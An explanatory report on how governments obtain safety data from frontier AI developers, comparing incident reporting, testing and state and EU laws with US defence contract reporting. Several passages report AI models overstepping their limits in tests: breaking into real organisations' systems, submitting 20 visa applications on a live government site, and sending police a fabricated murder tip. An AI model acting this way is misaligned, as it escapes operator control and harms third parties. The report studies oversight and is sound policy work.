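# How governments obtain timely, comparable safety data from private AI developers

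## What governments need to know and who holds the information

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Legislators usually define frontier developers by the computing power they use to train a model, and sometimes also by revenue. Governments want to know whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and whether they stay within the limits their operators set. They want the answers early enough to act on them. Private companies hold most of the evidence, so officials must ask for it, buy it, require it by law or produce it by testing the models directly.

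*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an information gap between industry and government. It gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts left out foundation models, the large multi-purpose models on which chatbots run. The paper notes that aviation regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products so that they can judge the likely effect on markets. AI regulators had no similar access at the time. It argues that reporting by developers would alert the people who must deal with the risks, give developers a reason to take more care, and let policymakers see enough of the technology to choose sensible rules.

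### What developers hold and what governments see

A developer's records begin before a model exists, with training plans that set out the computing power, the data and the behaviour that training will reward. Once a model runs, staff and hired outsiders test it for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code or giving useful advice on pathogens, and try to break its safeguards. Kolt and colleagues add records of incidents and near misses, statistics on customer use, and the company's procedures for security and for screening staff and customers, including occasions when those procedures failed. Some of the most informative material comes from internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, and nobody outside the company sees this use.

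Much of this information exists in raw form as transcripts, which record what a model received, produced and did in one session. Developers hold enormous numbers of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched that many transcripts for models that had reached the open internet during tests, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and used its own models to help work out what had happened. An outside agency cannot run such a search unless the company gives it access.

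Governments mostly have only the information that companies volunteer or publish, such as the technical reports that accompany new models. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs agencies to negotiate voluntary access to models before release and rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Members of Congress also request information by letter. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, led a demand for information about Anthropic's security incidents on 10 August 2026, and the company replied two weeks later. A follow-up letter from his office, sent months after some of the incidents, asked for, among other things, the internal rules that determine when Anthropic's staff must report an incident to the leadership and when the company must tell the government.

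A small episode from October 2026 illustrates the imbalance. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that models under test had acted on outside websites in ways it had not intended. In one example, a model assigned to fill in a practice copy of a government form could not use the copy, found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not name the agency, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), but the State Department confirmed that Anthropic's models had sent 20 visa applications through its live site. The department processed none of them because all were incomplete, and it said that nobody had hacked its systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the practice form and the visa applications as one event. That is likely, though Anthropic's report did not connect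 them.

The damage was close to nil, but the incident should interest officials because the government learned the cause from the company. The department had received 20 incomplete applications through its own website, and Anthropic told the government where they came from. Anthropic had discovered the cases in late September, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that it then briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. If the company had not looked for the cases, or had not reported them, the applications would have remained unexplained.

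### Four kinds of data

Safety data can reach a government in four forms. They differ in what sets the flow going and in who does the measuring.

A *regular report* is a safety report due on a fixed schedule or at a fixed stage, such as every quarter or before each release. The developer takes the measurements and writes the report. Because it is due even when nothing has gone wrong, readers can follow trends and treat a missing report as a warning.

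*Direct test results* come from tests that a government, or an assessor working for it, runs on the model, so officials need not take the company's word for the figures. On 4 August 2026, for instance, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without its cyber safeguards. The result is therefore better evidence of the model's tendencies under test conditions than of how the product that customers use behaves. Direct tests also cover only the models a developer hands over and the dangers a tester thinks to look for.

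An *incident report* is a notice to an authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has happened, so what gets reported depends on the definition. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices built around the *control incident*, an event in which an AI agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) takes significant actions that breach limits set by its operator, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, but in a control incident the AI system is the source, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains. An event falls outside the definition if an outsider tricked the agent by planting instructions in something it reads. The agencies also define a *near miss* as an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have led to one. Hoefer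 thinks the visa applications look very like a control incident, and they fit the definition well because the operator had limited the task to a practice form and the model left it without being told to.

*Contract performance data* is the information a supplier must give a government customer to show whether it is meeting the terms of its contract. It covers work done against the plan, money spent, faults found and, for an AI system, measures such as error rates or hours out of service. Defence ministries have collected such data from many contractors for decades. As the buyer, the government can withhold payment if the data does not arrive. However, a developer that sells the government nothing owes it no such data, and one that sells it a chatbot owes data about the chatbot but not about the developer's unreleased models.

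### Sharing, reporting and responding

Officials who want "better information flows" can mean quite different activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to distinguish three of them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, mostly before anything has gone wrong. It runs in several directions and depends on trust. *Incident reporting* runs one way, from the company to an authority, after a defined event, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. *Incident response* is the work of containing the event and repairing the damage. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead it, often under time pressure and before anyone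 fully understands what happened.

If governments confuse information sharing with reporting, so that a remark in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will say less there. The Forum has its own scheme to protect. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and so far they have piloted the exchange only among themselves. A government that confuses reporting with response can require reports and receive them on time but still have nobody on duty who can act on them.

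Of the four kinds of data, only incident reports clearly fit what the Forum calls incident reporting. A voluntary briefing on a new model before release is information sharing. A compulsory quarterly report fits neither category, because no event triggers it and it is not a mutual exchange. The scheme also leaves out contract data.

The Forum would leave near misses and other lower-severity events mainly to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad mandatory triggers make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, instead recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses, according to Hoefer. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, which is a reason to read its position with some care, but its worry about volume is sound. Any agency would struggle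 with thousands of notices about agents attempting actions that were blocked. However, the visa applications did no concrete harm, so a rule that covered only harm would have let Anthropic decide whether to disclose them.

### Who receives the data

Five government bodies come up often in discussions of this subject. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI. It also takes voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government and researches their risks. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency,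 receives the incident reports that a 2025 state law requires from frontier developers. The White House Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, coordinates federal AI policy under four officials from intelligence, defence, consumer protection and personnel.

Since autumn 2026, US federal agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", on the president's order. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, according to ANI's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*, so the term does not imply a system beyond human ability. CAISSI was called CAISI until the change, and before that the US AI Safety Institute.

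Kolt and colleagues argued that a government recipient should be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, have the resources and legal authority to act, and be independent enough to act impartially. A single body does not always have all four qualities. CAISSI has technical staff but depends on volunteers for its incident reports. The Super Intelligence Force has the president's backing, and on the day of Anthropic's disclosure it declared that notifying the government of incidents "is not optional", but it named no penalty for failing to do so. It also had no established process for receiving notices, and in mid-October it assigned Emil Michael, the defence official among its four leaders, to design one. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, which would be due at the start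 of February 2027 if counted from its founding.

### Speed against uniformity

Officials need safety data that is timely and comparable. Timely data arrives while they can still act on it, for example by warning other targets or pressing for a delay to a release. Comparable data uses the same definitions, units and test conditions across companies and from one quarter to the next, so that differences in the figures come from the AI systems rather than the counting method. These requirements conflict because early reports are incomplete and uniform ones take longer to prepare.

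Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how incomplete an early report can be, even when a company is trying to report fully. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company promised to update the post if details changed. It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch, and a wider scan found a fourth break-in, from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). Anthropic also engaged METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently under an initial eight-week agreement. The company then widened its search to less severe cases. The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also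 proved larger and more severe than first reported, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

If a regulator had kept a table of each developer's incidents through those months, Anthropic's count would have been three at the end of July, four in September and higher again in October. The rise would have reflected the company searching harder and counting milder cases. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have had a count of zero throughout and looked safest.

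Making such a table fair involves two steps that take time. Authorities first have to define terms precisely enough that companies apply them in the same way, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that they need the companies' help to do it. Each developer then has to convert its logs, severity scales and test set-ups to the common form. The Forum also warns that deadlines that assume the analysis of causes is finished will produce premature and unreliable reports. Its members have an interest in long deadlines because they would have to meet them, but Anthropic's revised count supports the warning.

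The first notice need not wait for a standard form or an analysis of causes. During a test on 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The company found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media, an opinion site. A spam filter had caught the tip before any detective read it. If a detective had read it, the police would have needed only one sentence from Anthropic, as early as possible, saying that the tip was false.

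An analyst comparing developers needs most of what that sentence leaves out, beginning with the date. Public accounts disagree on the dates of the visa applications. PJ Media puts 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026, while MeriTalk, citing the *New York Times*, puts all 20 between May and August 2026. An analyst compiling quarterly counts could not tell which quarter the case belongs in.

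## How defence buyers collect comparable data from many contractors

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys aircraft, ships and missiles from many companies that keep their books differently. To make their figures comparable, the department uses each contract to set the content, format and due date of every report. This works best for cost and schedule data, which the department has decades of practice collecting. Safety data arrives through separate, less uniform channels.

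Older descriptions of the system often give the wrong thresholds because the Department of War is rewriting its purchasing rules. Its buyers follow the government-wide Federal Acquisition Regulation and the department's supplement to it, the DFARS. Executive Order 14275 of 2025 directed agencies to keep only the provisions that a statute or sound purchasing requires. The department responded with "class deviations", memos directing its buyers to apply new text in place of the published code. Most took effect on 1 February 2026, and formal rulemaking is to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026). The department's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists the memos with their dates and is a good starting point for finding the current rule.

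### The contract and the standard form

A large defence contract has an attachment, the contract data requirements list, with one entry for each report the company must deliver. The Department of Defense's *IPMR CDRL Template*, a model entry for a monthly management report, has boxes for the title, the paragraph of the contract that creates the work, the office that wants the report, its frequency, the first delivery date, the recipients and an estimated price. The price estimate is useful because it shows an office roughly how much an unread report costs.

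The entry specifies the report by citing a *data item description*, a standing document that fixes the report's content and format for every contract that uses it. Companies on unrelated programmes must therefore submit the same fields in the same format. To keep programme offices from adding their own fields, the Department of Defense stated in its description of an earlier monthly report that offices could tailor the entry, but that requiring more than the description specified was against department policy.

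Data reported on a standard form is comparable only if companies sort their work under the same headings. MIL-STD-881, a military standard, therefore sets out a *work breakdown structure*, a tree that divides a weapon system into parts. An aircraft programme is divided into the air vehicle, training, testing and so on, and the air vehicle into airframe, engines, electronics and other parts. The standard fixes the upper levels for each type of system and defines what belongs under each heading. Contractors extend the tree downwards to suit their own work. The Department of Defense published revision E in October 2020.

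Contractors submit the main report built on this tree every month. They used to send cost and schedule figures separately, in a contract performance report and an integrated master schedule. The Department of Defense merged the two into one report description in July 2012, according to AcqNotes' *Integrated Program Management Report*, a reference page on defence purchasing. The department's *DI-MGMT-81861C* (2021) describes the successor to that merged report, the Integrated Program Management Data and Analysis Report (IPMDAR).

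IPMDAR consists mostly of machine-readable data, according to Department of Defense slides that compare it with the older report. The contractor submits one dataset on cost and another on schedule, both in JSON, a text format that software can process directly. It also submits the schedule file from its own planning software and a written explanation of where and why the work has departed from the plan. The older report also included tables laid out for human readers, which IPMDAR drops. *Introduction to the IPMDAR Data Deliverable*, by the consultancy Humphreys & Associates, explains that the shared format and the headings of MIL-STD-881 let the department analyse many programmes together. The consultancy sells help with these reports, but its account of the file format describes published specifications.

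### Earned value

The cost and schedule figures follow *earned value management*, which compares work planned, work done and money spent, so that buyers can judge contracts by the same ratios. Finished work counts at its budgeted cost. A task budgeted at $10 million has an earned value of $10 million when finished, even if the contractor spent $15 million.

Take a contract with a total budget of $500 million. By the end of its second year the plan called for $200 million of work. The contractor has completed work that the plan priced at $160 million, and it has spent $200 million. A report that set only spending against the plan would show 200 against 200 and raise no concern. Earned value gives three further figures:

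- Cost efficiency = completed work ÷ spending = 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8
- Schedule efficiency = completed work ÷ planned work = 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8
- Forecast total = budget ÷ cost efficiency = 500 ÷ 0.8 = $625 million

Each dollar spent has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work, and the contractor has done 80% of the work scheduled by now. If its cost efficiency stays the same, the contract will overrun by $125 million.

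The forecast depends on that assumption. The plan priced the remaining work at $340 million. If the contractor did all of it on budget, the total would be 200 + 340, or $540 million. When a late contractor is likely to spend extra on catching up, analysts use a more pessimistic formula that divides the remaining work by the product of the two ratios. That gives 200 + 340 ÷ 0.64, or about $731 million. To finish within the original $500 million, the contractor would have to do $340 million of work with its remaining $300 million, an efficiency of 1.13. A contractor that has managed 0.8 so far is unlikely to do that, and an official can cite these figures to the company.

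Because the ratios do not depend on size, a $50 million contract at 0.9 is doing better than this one at 0.8. However, a ratio for a whole contract does not show which part is over budget, and ratios for the parts are comparable only if companies divide the work in the same way. Suppose two aircraft makers have each spent $60 million on flight software but completed only $36 million of the planned work. Each has also spent $40 million on the electronics that run the software, and that work is on budget. The first company reports both items under electronics, so its electronics ratio is 76 ÷ 100, or 0.76. The second reports the software under general engineering, so its electronics ratio is 40 ÷ 40, or 1.0. An official comparing the electronics ratios would prefer the second company, although both are equally over budget. If both companies must report the software under the same heading, their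 electronics ratios will match.

Even a common breakdown leaves some weaknesses in the data. Completed work is partly a judgement, and the contractor makes the first estimate of whether a half-written program is 40% or 60% done. The schedule ratio also loses its meaning near the end of a contract, because completed work equals planned work once everything is finished, so the ratio returns to 1.0 even if delivery came three years late. Contractors can also ask to reset the plan when they fall far behind, and a reset that erases past variances makes a troubled contract look healthy again.

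Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 34*, in force since February 2026, a contractor needs approval to reset the plan and must address in its request whether the old variances will be kept. Government and contractor must review the original plan together within 180 days of the award, and the government may inspect the underlying records. If officials find a serious weakness in the contractor's system, the company has 30 days to respond to the first finding and 45 days after the final one to fix the problem or submit a plan for fixing it. Officials can withhold payments if they disapprove the system and the contract contains a standard clause on business systems.

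### The central stores

Contractors originally sent these reports to the programme office that ran their contract, and headquarters relied on what the offices passed on. A July 2007 memorandum, which the Department of Defense's *CR Manual* cites as its authority, set up a central repository for earned value data, giving the Pentagon and the armed services one authoritative copy. An archived page, the Department of Defense's *EVM Central Repository Overview*, counted about 80 programmes and 210 contracts and tasks reporting at a time when only the largest programmes had to submit. With the newer report, every unclassified programme that must use it has to submit, whatever its size. According to the Department of Defense's *About the EVM-CR*, cost and schedule data are due every month and a report on contract funds every quarter.

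A separate database, the Cost Assessment Data Enterprise (CADE), holds data on what weapons actually cost to build, which analysts use to estimate the price of future systems. It brings together cost reports that analysts used to look up in separate collections. Its reporting rules are stricter about comparability than the earned value rules. In its bid, a company must show how it will convert its accounting figures into the department's standard categories and separate one-off costs from recurring ones. It must also use actual transactions instead of shares of overhead as far as possible. The government approves a reporting plan for each contract, so the two sides can settle the conversion before the first report arrives. Companies must report on contracts above $50 million on major weapons programmes, and on contracts of $20 million to $50 million if the programme manager asks for it and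 the Pentagon's cost office agrees.

Government officials, rather than contractors, write the entries in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS). They rate a contractor's quality, timeliness, cost control and management on a five-step scale from exceptional to unsatisfactory, and the contractor may comment. Other buyers consult the ratings when they choose a supplier. Agencies once kept such ratings in their own systems. The government later maintained one system for writing them and another for reading them, and merged the two in 2019.

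Both chambers of Congress drafted versions of the 2026 defence act under which CPARS would record specific negative events using a standard scoring method and drop positive and neutral assessments, according to SmallGovCon's *2026 NDAA*, which appeared before the chambers reconciled their drafts. This would replace much subjective praise with countable facts. But a company with 40 contracts could collect more entries than a company with two even if it performed better on each, so buyers would also need to know how much work each company had done. The department issued its rewritten rules on contract administration, the part of the regulation that covers performance ratings, on 6 March 2026. According to GovWin's *Small Business Sections in the FY 2026 NDAA*, the act as passed also allows buyers to consider a company's commercial record. This helps firms that have never sold to the military.

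### What the reforms changed

| Rule | Earlier | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor must use an earned value system (cost-reimbursement and incentive contracts) | From $20 million | From $50 million |
| Government must approve that system | From $50 million until 2015, then from $100 million | From $100 million |
| Industry standard for such systems | 32 guidelines | 27 guidelines |
| Estimated total cost at which a weapon counts as a "major system" | Above $540 million | Above $1.3 billion |
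| Outside certification of suppliers' cybersecurity | Next phase due in November 2026 | Next phase suspended |

Humphreys & Associates' *Revitalizing Earned Value Management Systems (EVMS)* describes the first three changes, and the department's texts confirm the contract thresholds. The current rule discourages earned value on firm-fixed-price contracts, where the company pays for any overrun, and a buyer needs a waiver to apply it. The rule also exempts contracts mainly for software, which would include most purchases of AI models.

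The 2026 defence act raised the threshold at which a system counts as major. JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* expects this change to free a large group of contracts from earned value altogether. That may overstate the effect on defence contracts, because the department's February text bases the requirement on a contract's value and type, not on whether the weapon is a major system. Either way, the department will receive less data from contracts between $20 million and $50 million, for which earned value is now optional.

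Some of the department's texts are inconsistent with one another. The clause it issued in February 2026 still calls for the contract performance report and the integrated master schedule, two reports that the department merged in 2012. The clause also lists 16 high-risk guidelines by number, up to number 32, but the edition of the standard published that month has only 27 guidelines. Contractors and inspectors can work around such mismatches, but any comparison across years has to allow for the change in numbering.

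### Hazards and defective parts

MIL-STD-882, the department's standard for system safety, gives contractors a common scale for hazards. Version E, issued in 2012, grades each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by likelihood, from frequent to improbable. A catastrophic hazard is one that could kill someone or cause a loss of $10 million or more. The two grades together give a risk level, and a more senior official must accept the risk in writing at higher levels. The contractor and the programme office keep a hazard tracking system that records each hazard, the measures considered, the evidence that the chosen measures work, and who accepted the remaining risk.

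The standard treats software separately because its probability of failure is hard to estimate. It grades software by how much control the software has over dangerous equipment and by how severe a failure could be, and a higher grade calls for more thorough design checks and testing.

Hazard records are much harder to compare across companies than cost figures, even with the common scale. The probability grades depend largely on the contractor's own analysis, and the records generally stay with the programme instead of being sent to a central store each month. An official can find out whether one programme has dealt with its hazards but cannot easily rank ten contractors by safety.

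The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) shares alerts about defective and counterfeit parts. If one manufacturer discovers that a batch of bolts cracks under load, its alert identifies the part and the supplier so that other participants can check whether they have fitted the same bolts. A federal rule that took effect in December 2019 required contractors to check these alerts and to report any counterfeit part, or any serious defect in a part with many uses, within 60 days of becoming aware of it. The rule did not cover purchases of commercial products. The current overhaul applies to the whole regulation, so buyers should take the clause's wording from the revised text.

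GIDEP is useful because one alert can protect every other user of the part. The number of alerts is a poor measure of which company makes the safest equipment, since a company that tests its bolts more often will send more alerts. Anthropic's incident count similarly rose when it searched more transcripts.

### Cyber incidents within 72 hours

The department's strictest deadline applies to cyber incidents. Under DFARS 252.204-7012, a contractor must report an incident through a single web portal within 72 hours of discovering it. The clause, whose current text is in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), covers contractors whose systems hold sensitive but unclassified defence information and some that provide critical support such as airlift. Reportable incidents include events with only a potentially adverse effect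 on a system or its data, so a contractor cannot wait until it has confirmed a theft.

The contractor must also review which computers, data and accounts the attacker reached, send any malicious software to the department's Cyber Crime Center, and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report. If the department asks, the contractor must give investigators access to further information and equipment. The department can therefore accept an incomplete first report, because the evidence for a fuller one is preserved. Another clause, on banned Chinese and Russian telecommunications equipment, requires the report in two stages. The contractor must identify the item and its supplier within three business days, and explain its preventive measures within another 30.

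In return, the department must protect information that would identify the company or reveal its trade secrets, though it may pass reports to investigators and other bodies that need them. A support contractor that handles a report may use it only to help the government, and the company that filed the report can sue the support contractor for misuse. Filing a defence report does not release a contractor from its duties under civilian rules.

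Many incident reports came late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in 2022. About 51% of contractors' reports reached the department more than four days after discovery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the audit. The deadline is three days, so at least that share missed it. The auditors also found that the reports often lacked detail.

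The department's own records were no better. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* covers incidents on military networks from 2015 to 2021, which the units guarding those networks recorded in an internal database. Of those entries, 91% gave no date of discovery, so nobody could tell whether the units had reported on time, and 68% did not record how the attacker got in. Entries were incomplete partly because the database made only 13 of the 46 fields in department guidance compulsory and lacked some of the others. Two of the units, which together entered 69% of the incidents, recorded each incident only after resolving it. No organisation had clear responsibility for checking that entries were complete.

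The same units also did not tell the Cyber Crime Center, which collects contractors' reports, about incidents they found while monitoring contractors' connections to military networks. These figures are several years old, and the department was already rewriting its guidance at the time of the audit.

Rules for checking suppliers' security before an incident have loosened since then. The department had planned to require many suppliers to be certified by outside assessors from November 2026, but in July 2026 it suspended that step and told buyers to rely on self-assessment. Government staff can still assess suppliers themselves, and their results override a supplier's own score, but the 72-hour report has become a more important source of evidence about suppliers with weak security.

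### Suppliers and resident inspectors

A main contractor may do only part of the work itself, so the department uses *flow-down*, a contract term that the main contractor must impose on its own suppliers. Earned value duties apply to the suppliers that the contract designates, which send their monthly figures to the main contractor for use in its own report. Cost reporting applies to suppliers at any tier with subcontracts above $50 million on major programmes. The cyber clause applies unaltered to any supplier that handles the protected information or provides the critical support.

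Cyber reports take a different route from cost data. A supplier reports the incident directly to the department and gives the company above it only the report's reference number. This saves time and spares the supplier from sending its customer the details of its security failure, while the main contractor still learns that an incident has happened.

Flow-down has limits as a means of enforcement. The earned value clause does not pass its provisions for finding weaknesses and withholding payment on to subcontractors, so the government has to act against a poor supplier through the main contractor. Each extra tier of subcontractors adds a company that may misunderstand the rule or leave it out of a subcontract.

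The Defense Contract Management Agency also keeps staff at the plants of large contractors, where they inspect products, follow production and require companies to correct faults. The agency decides whether earned value systems comply with the standard, using data tests to help find implausible patterns. Humphreys & Associates reports that the agency has cut these to 60 standard tests, 10 conditional ones and 72 of low priority. Unlike a central database, inspectors can compare a reported milestone with what they see on the factory floor, but they are less help with property elsewhere in the supply chain.

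### The F-35 spare parts

The F-35 fighter is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon system. The US armed services, partner countries and foreign buyers share a pool of spare parts that contractors manage at more than 50 locations around the world. The pool's records have caused problems for years. In June 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, had delivered parts without usable electronic logbooks, which record each part's history and remaining life. The military had spent up to $303 million on labour since 2015 to deal with parts that were not ready to install.

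GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023) describes a larger gap, in which the government had accepted the parts but kept no property record of its own for pool parts at other companies' sites. The main contractors held that information. Since 2018 one of them had lost, damaged or destroyed more than a million parts, worth over $85 million, and the F-35 programme office had reviewed less than 2% of the losses. The same contractor had not reported more than 900,000 parts worth over $66 million, according to 19FortyFive, a defence news site.

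The losses average about $85 a part, which is small beside a programme that will cost $1.7 trillion over its life, but the office could not check the numbers. AviationPros' *Pentagon Cannot Account for Thousands of F-35 Parts, GAO Says* reports that the office had spent about $12 million on an inventory and still could not state the cost, quantity and location of the parts in the pool.

One cause was a dispute over whether the parts counted as "government-furnished property", which would require contractors to account for them and report losses under established rules. Officials and contractors had disagreed about this since 2015, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The dispute also delayed decisions about unwanted parts. GAO found that in October 2022 more than 19,000 were waiting for instructions from the programme office, some for as long as five years. In an earlier audit, GAO had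 warned that the department had no clear policy for tracking the F-35 parts it bought. Without an agreed category, contractors did not have to use the standard loss report, and the programme office had no records of its own to check what they told it.

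## Choosing a legal power to require the data

A defence contractor sends monthly reports because its contract requires them. Much of what officials want from AI developers concerns models that no government has bought, so they need another power to get it. Since 2023 governments have tried emergency powers, statutes, executive demands with no statute behind them, and investigations. These powers bind different companies, carry very different penalties and take anywhere from a day to several years to produce data.

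### The Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey industries that supply the armed forces.

President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order covered companies developing, or intending to develop, very large general-purpose models with possible military or other dangerous uses. Until the Department of Commerce set its own threshold, that meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights (its learned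 numbers) and the results of adversarial safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting the data. At the end of January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to make developers report to the department, including on their safety tests. The government was therefore requiring data from developers within three months, even though Congress had passed no AI safety law.

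In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, listing any training run or cluster above the thresholds. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Under the Act, the penalty for wilful refusal was a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine was too small to trouble these companies, but their executives would have taken the prison term seriously.

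Opponents argued that Congress had meant the Act for defence supplies and that Biden was using it to regulate a civilian industry without legislation. The department replied that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were reliable and secure. No court settled the argument, and the department never finished the rule. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to end the Biden-era measures on advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

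The Act keeps company submissions confidential, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of the reports or whether officials could compare them. The programme ended because it depended on an executive order, which a new president could cancel in a day.

The Trump administration has used other fast powers against a developer, though not to collect safety data. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. In February the defence secretary had announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic sued. One court permanently struck down a designation, partly because it breached the Constitution, but an appeals court let a second one stand, so the Department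 of War can still remove the company's products from its systems. Officials who can restrict a company's sales within days have leverage when they ask it for information, but the court rulings limit how freely they can use that leverage.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for developers' staff. All covered developers must report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. "Large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The state therefore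 receives some information about models that have not been released to customers.

A developer's published framework is legally binding, and the state can fine a company that breaks its promises. The rules can therefore change with the technology without new legislation. But company lawyers have a reason to make few, vague promises, and different companies' promises may not be comparable.

The fine is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

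California officials said that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, one of the year's most serious events, fell below the reporting threshold in the state's law, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from companies' own disclosures, breached firms, outside researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

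New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 but requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the agreed version in December 2025, with maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can sue to collect the fines, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

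Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Connecticut's narrower law covers whistleblowers and companies' internal channels for reporting risks.

All these laws rest on state legislative power, which the federal government can contest in court. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a unit to challenge state AI laws it considers inconsistent with federal policy. A department memo of 13 October merged the unit and its cases into a broader task force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). If that task force defeated SB 53 in court, the federal government would have no compulsory reporting system of its own to replace California's.

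### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act covers more companies because its threshold is ten times lower. Its safety duties apply to any company, wherever it is based, that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

Developers can comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed and Meta has declined to sign. A company that has not signed must prove its compliance in another way. According to the Commission's guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

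The Commission's power to demand information is the most useful part of the Act for an official who needs a specific answer. The Commission can require a developer to provide documents and information, but it must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model and demand technical access to do so. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, and it first used the information power that month.

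EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

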